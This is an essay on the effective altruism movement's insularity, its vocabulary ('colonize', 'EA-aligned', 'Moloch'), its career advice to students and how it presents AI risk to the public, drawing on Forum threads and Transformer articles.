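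*Doing EA Better* adds that EA "confuses value-alignment and seniority with expertise", and that its funders and employers often prefer inexperienced people who share the movement's outlook to experts who don't. One example it gives of ignored criticism is an EA contest entry that warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The entry won nothing, and his company FTX later collapsed. Ignoring the warning was costly, but one warning that came true doesn't show how many others deserved to be ignored. The contributors are also anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check the experiences they report.

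In AI safety, relying on a small circle saves time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, as saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. That is a long time when new models appear every few months. People who already know each other can share results at once and spend less time vetting strangers.

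They can also miss what outsiders know. Transformer reports complaints from academic language researchers that newcomers studying the inner workings of AI models rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. It also describes researchers, funders and friends living and working so close together that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer is itself connected to this circle through its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

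*Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* asks how to do better, on the question of whether AI might lead to extinction, than deferring to the "largest and smartest" expert group, which it says seems to be EA. A commenter replied that EA isn't an expert group on AI, and that they would defer to AI experts, or to the world at large, more than to EA alone. Deferring to AI experts makes sense for technical questions, because researchers who have tested a model know things that most Forum users can't find out for themselves. But those researchers have no special knowledge of how much a person born in 2300 should count against one who needs a bednet now.

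## Reactions: how the case sounds to newcomers and outsiders

Kirsten regularly saw EAs argue that working on the far future is exciting because people will one day colonize the galaxy. She understood that a bigger future appealed to them as a chance to have more impact. But the claim made her think of expansion and empire, and her reaction was "I should be suspicious of these people and their plans."

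Another user asked whether EAs should drop this kind of argument or just the word "colonize", and suggested "populate the galaxy" to emphasize that space has no native populations to harm. A further suggestion was "fill the universe/galaxy with life".

"Populate" avoids a misunderstanding, since "colonize" can imply that somebody already lives on other planets, which is false as far as anyone knows. But Khorton was suspicious of the people using the word. An empire also gives power to the people who run it, and a company that owned the first settlements would have that power even if every planet had been empty. For a listener who worries about this, "populate" describes the same plan but makes the danger harder to notice.

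Speakers could find out which kind of listener they have by describing the plan without either verb, and saying who would pay for the ships, who would write the settlers' laws and whether anyone could call it off. If the listener relaxes, they were objecting to the word. Khorton probably wouldn't have relaxed, because she wanted an outside-view forecast of how EAs would treat people left out of their decisions.

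Khorton wrote that she was "60% sure" that LessWrong users' "Moloch" meant almost exactly the same thing as social justice activists' "kyriarchy", and joked about programming her browser to replace one word with the other. Moloch is a nickname for competition that pushes everyone into a result nobody wanted, as when AI companies cut safety testing because their rivals have. Kyriarchy means overlapping systems of domination, such as those based on race, sex and class. The ideas overlap, but a kyriarchy benefits the people at the top, while competition can trap even the heads of the AI companies. A speaker who switches words to suit an audience may therefore also change who gets the blame.

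### What a label promises

Khorton was becoming concerned that the label "EA-aligned organisation" did more harm than good. Any organization could adopt it, and she thought some of those using it had little or even negative impact. Yet people who said they did operations work at an EA organization were greeted warmly and treated as high-status, "even if they could do much more good outside EA". She thought the term "high-impact organisation" would give people better incentives.

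Someone who wrote for CEA had "exactly the opposite intuition". This writer thought "EA-aligned" only meant that an organization had some connection to the community, such as through its staff or funders, and anyone could check whether it had a grant from Open Philanthropy. By calling itself "high-impact", an organization could declare itself good before anyone could object. The writer asked whether "high-impact" applied to Amazon, since 80,000 Hours listed jobs there, and whether it applied to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization whose value EAs had argued about at length. Another commenter had a different reason for preferring Khorton's term. They thought "EA-aligned" could sound judgmental or slightly cult-like to outsiders.

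The writer is right that "high-impact" is harder to check, but that doesn't address Khorton's complaint about status. A grant shows that somebody in the community vouched for an organization, and Khorton objected to people treating that as a measure of how much good its staff do. The writer's best alternative was to name the work, as in "malaria prevention org". Someone who says "I test AI models for dangerous abilities" gives a stranger something to ask about without first claiming to do good.

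Others in the movement had noticed the same incentive. *The career and the community* (2019) criticizes social dynamics that push new graduates toward EA organizations when most should build skills and connections first. *Getting People Excited About More EA Careers* argues that community builders may disproportionately reward people for wanting such jobs when many highly qualified applicants can't get one. As a result, rejected applicants may lose motivation and talent may go to the wrong places. Neither piece establishes how strong the effect is, and the first acknowledges making many unsubstantiated claims, but both make it less likely that Khorton was generalizing from a few conversations.

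### Who carries the movement's name

Kirsten also complained about people who avoid labels altogether. She accepted that there were good reasons to keep one's identity small, but thought some people used this as an excuse not to identify as anything. This annoyed her partly because labels are useful shortcuts (an EA has "probably heard of malaria") and partly because she felt these people were free riders. If someone attempted a military coup in the name of EA, people who had never called themselves EAs could ignore it. Those who had would suffer for it, so they had the most reason to stop others from recklessly making everyone look bad. She wanted more people to take the "big scary step" of joining and then work to improve the group's reputation.

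One user replied that people who don't identify as EAs surely pose less of a risk to the movement's reputation. Someone, probably Khorton, conceded that it "goes both ways". Another user avoided the noun "effective altruist" so that newcomers would feel welcome before they were ready for a label, and because "effective" suggests a confidence in one's own impact that many in the community lack. A commenter who disagreed argued that non-Christians can attend church and wouldn't feel more comfortable if nobody there used the word "Christian".

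Outsiders often don't go by what people call themselves, although the reply about reputation assumes they do. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from spring 2026 ("normies" are ordinary people), reports that the public can hardly separate AI safety from EA any more. An AI safety researcher who has never used the EA label may therefore still affect EA's reputation. The article also describes the arrest of a 20-year-old man after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the AI race. Posting on an open server is a very weak affiliation, but PauseAI still publicly condemned the attack.

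Khorton's remedy of having more declared members is limited here too. It would give more people a reason to speak up, but those people can't restrain somebody they barely know.

### What to tell a student

AF (2021) asked the Forum, in *What are some convincing arguments & pieces of evidence*, for evidence that people from many backgrounds could have enjoyable careers in a top EA cause. AF told members of a university group that working on the most pressing problems involved no real sacrifice of wellbeing, and this problem came up constantly in running the group.

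Khorton suggested letting students find out for themselves by trying a summer internship, volunteering or a class related to one of the world's top problems, while also exploring whatever had attracted them since childhood. She expected many to find it satisfying to see how they could help. But she wrote that some might be happier with their old interest, "and we shouldn't try to deceive those people!" AF hadn't really considered this option and agreed that people shouldn't be deceived.

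Misha Yagudin, who seconded her answer, doubted the claim that AF wanted to prove. He wrote that the top causes had been "selected for impact", without regard to whether they suited many kinds of people. He added that work on existential risk was mainly on AI and biosecurity, and that an AI company like DeepMind probably hired few graduates in nursing, education or history. AF thought the field also needed people in government and the media. At least some of them have since joined it. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, previously worked in television and video production for decades. He told Transformer that he had known nothing about AI until a couple of years earlier.

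Yagudin acknowledged that urgent problems, especially AI risk, might change the advice. A student who expects AGI in five years may not want to spend a summer on a childhood interest. He also called short timelines and existential risk "psychoactive" and thought people should encounter them carefully. Khorton's proposal fits that caution because a student can take a class and form a view of the problem before committing to a career in it. But internships are scarce, and a student who doesn't get one learns little about whether the work would suit them.

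Newcomers also notice how much space each cause gets. MaxDalton's *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition* (2018) presented CEA's free introduction to the movement. One critic calculated that AI took up 45.7 percent of the pages on causes. In the articles on poverty and animals, more than half the text was about why a reader might not choose that cause. The critic compared AI's share of the pages with a survey in which 16 percent of EAs put AI first, and thought any newcomer would conclude that the community had settled on AI.

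Another commenter counted staff at 17 EA organizations and found that about 66 percent worked at ones focused on the far future, 22 percent on poverty and 12 percent on animals. By that measure, the 45 percent figure for AI was not far off. Others objected that the count left out EAs in governments and ordinary charities, as well as several animal groups.

Dalton argued that AI risk needed more background because it was more unusual than global health and easier to misinterpret, a reason unrelated to representation. This makes sense for a single chapter, but a reader who sees three articles on AI will assume that AI matters more, even if the editor only meant that it is harder to explain. Dalton apologized for how the book came across and promised to make clear that it was CEA's own selection. Several critics had mainly wanted this clarification and had proposed calling the book CEA's guide.

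### Beyond one person's reaction

Khorton's report about "colonize" is good evidence of how one thoughtful, sympathetic reader heard the word, but it doesn't show how many others hear it that way. Some people may dislike the same pitch for other reasons. A psychology professor on the Forum warned that many religious and conservative people would see nothing worth saving in a future run by machines, even if it spread across the galaxy.

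The professor was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued in 2022 that EAs should usually talk to the public about existential risk instead of longtermism, since people can care about existential risk without being longtermists. The professor agreed that this message was more urgent and vivid, but he thought people who already accepted it also needed hopeful visions to keep them from burnout and fatalism.

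MacAskill answered Alexander with evidence from Rethink Priorities, a research organization that had tested messages on the educated public. He reported that longtermism and existential risk did about equally well, but that "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did a fair amount better than "existential risk" as names for the danger. A commenter thought two of the three best messages were mostly about risk, which would favor Alexander's emphasis even if his preferred term did poorly. The same commenter couldn't find the study on Rethink's website and asked to see the data. Without the sample size and scores, readers can't tell how large a difference "a fair amount" is.

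The test included no message specifically about AI. When people rated how much the government should prepare for about ten risks, AI came last, but that was before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

A proper test of Khorton's reaction would randomly give people one of two versions of a speech, differing only in the verb, and ask whether they trusted the speaker. Suppose 40 percent trust the speaker who says "populate", and one person in ten reacts as Khorton did and would not trust a speaker who says "colonize". If those people would otherwise have trusted the speaker at the same rate as everyone else, trust falls to 36 percent. Researchers would need about 2,300 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 200 per version, they would probably not detect it, even though the word had put off a tenth of listeners.

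Transformer reports that most people in the US feel uncomfortable about AI's current trajectory, and cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favorably, on net, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. These results suggest that many Americans would listen to a case for slowing AI down. But the polls don't compare ways of making that case, so they can't show whether "existential risk" would persuade more people than "longtermism", or whether either term would put off people who are already worried.

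People who worry about AI may not be worried about the same thing as AI safety advocates. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Someone can be very afraid of extinction and still rank it below job losses, but a speaker who opens with extinction is probably starting with the listener's least pressing concern.

For years, many people in and around AI safety preferred a small, well-informed audience. *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019) recommended $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and praised him for presenting it as a technical problem and keeping it out of politics. His own channel averaged around 20,000 views per video. In the same discussion, the founder of a hotel for people working on EA projects said he had turned down about 20 media requests, largely because he feared mass coverage would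 distort EA's ideas. He wasn't fully sure this was right, because there was "basically no data" on how such coverage affected the movement.

The people Transformer interviewed in 2026 mostly wanted a much larger audience. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thought protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers would draw crowds that protests about extinction never would. He described the underlying problem as billionaires without guardrails trying to concentrate power. This explanation is closer to kyriarchy than to Moloch, and it may well persuade more people, but it implies that replacing the billionaires would help. If competition drives companies to take risks, their replacements would face the same pressure.

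Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, feared that a movement about everything would eventually drop existential risk, and that a badly run one would squander the experts' credibility. Sherman's experience gives Leicht some support. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he had said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. His language had the vividness and urgency that people praise in messages about existential risk, but he said he regretted it.

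Sherman said that extinction was his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." Kirsten wrote that she found it annoying when people argued for a policy for reasons other than their real ones, though she thought the tactic very useful and not necessarily wrong. Sherman was at least open about his reasons. A parent who joins a campaign against a data center beside a school, and learns months later that its organizers care mostly about human extinction, may react to them much as Khorton did to the people with plans for the galaxy. The organizers could avoid that by telling her their main concern at the first meeting.
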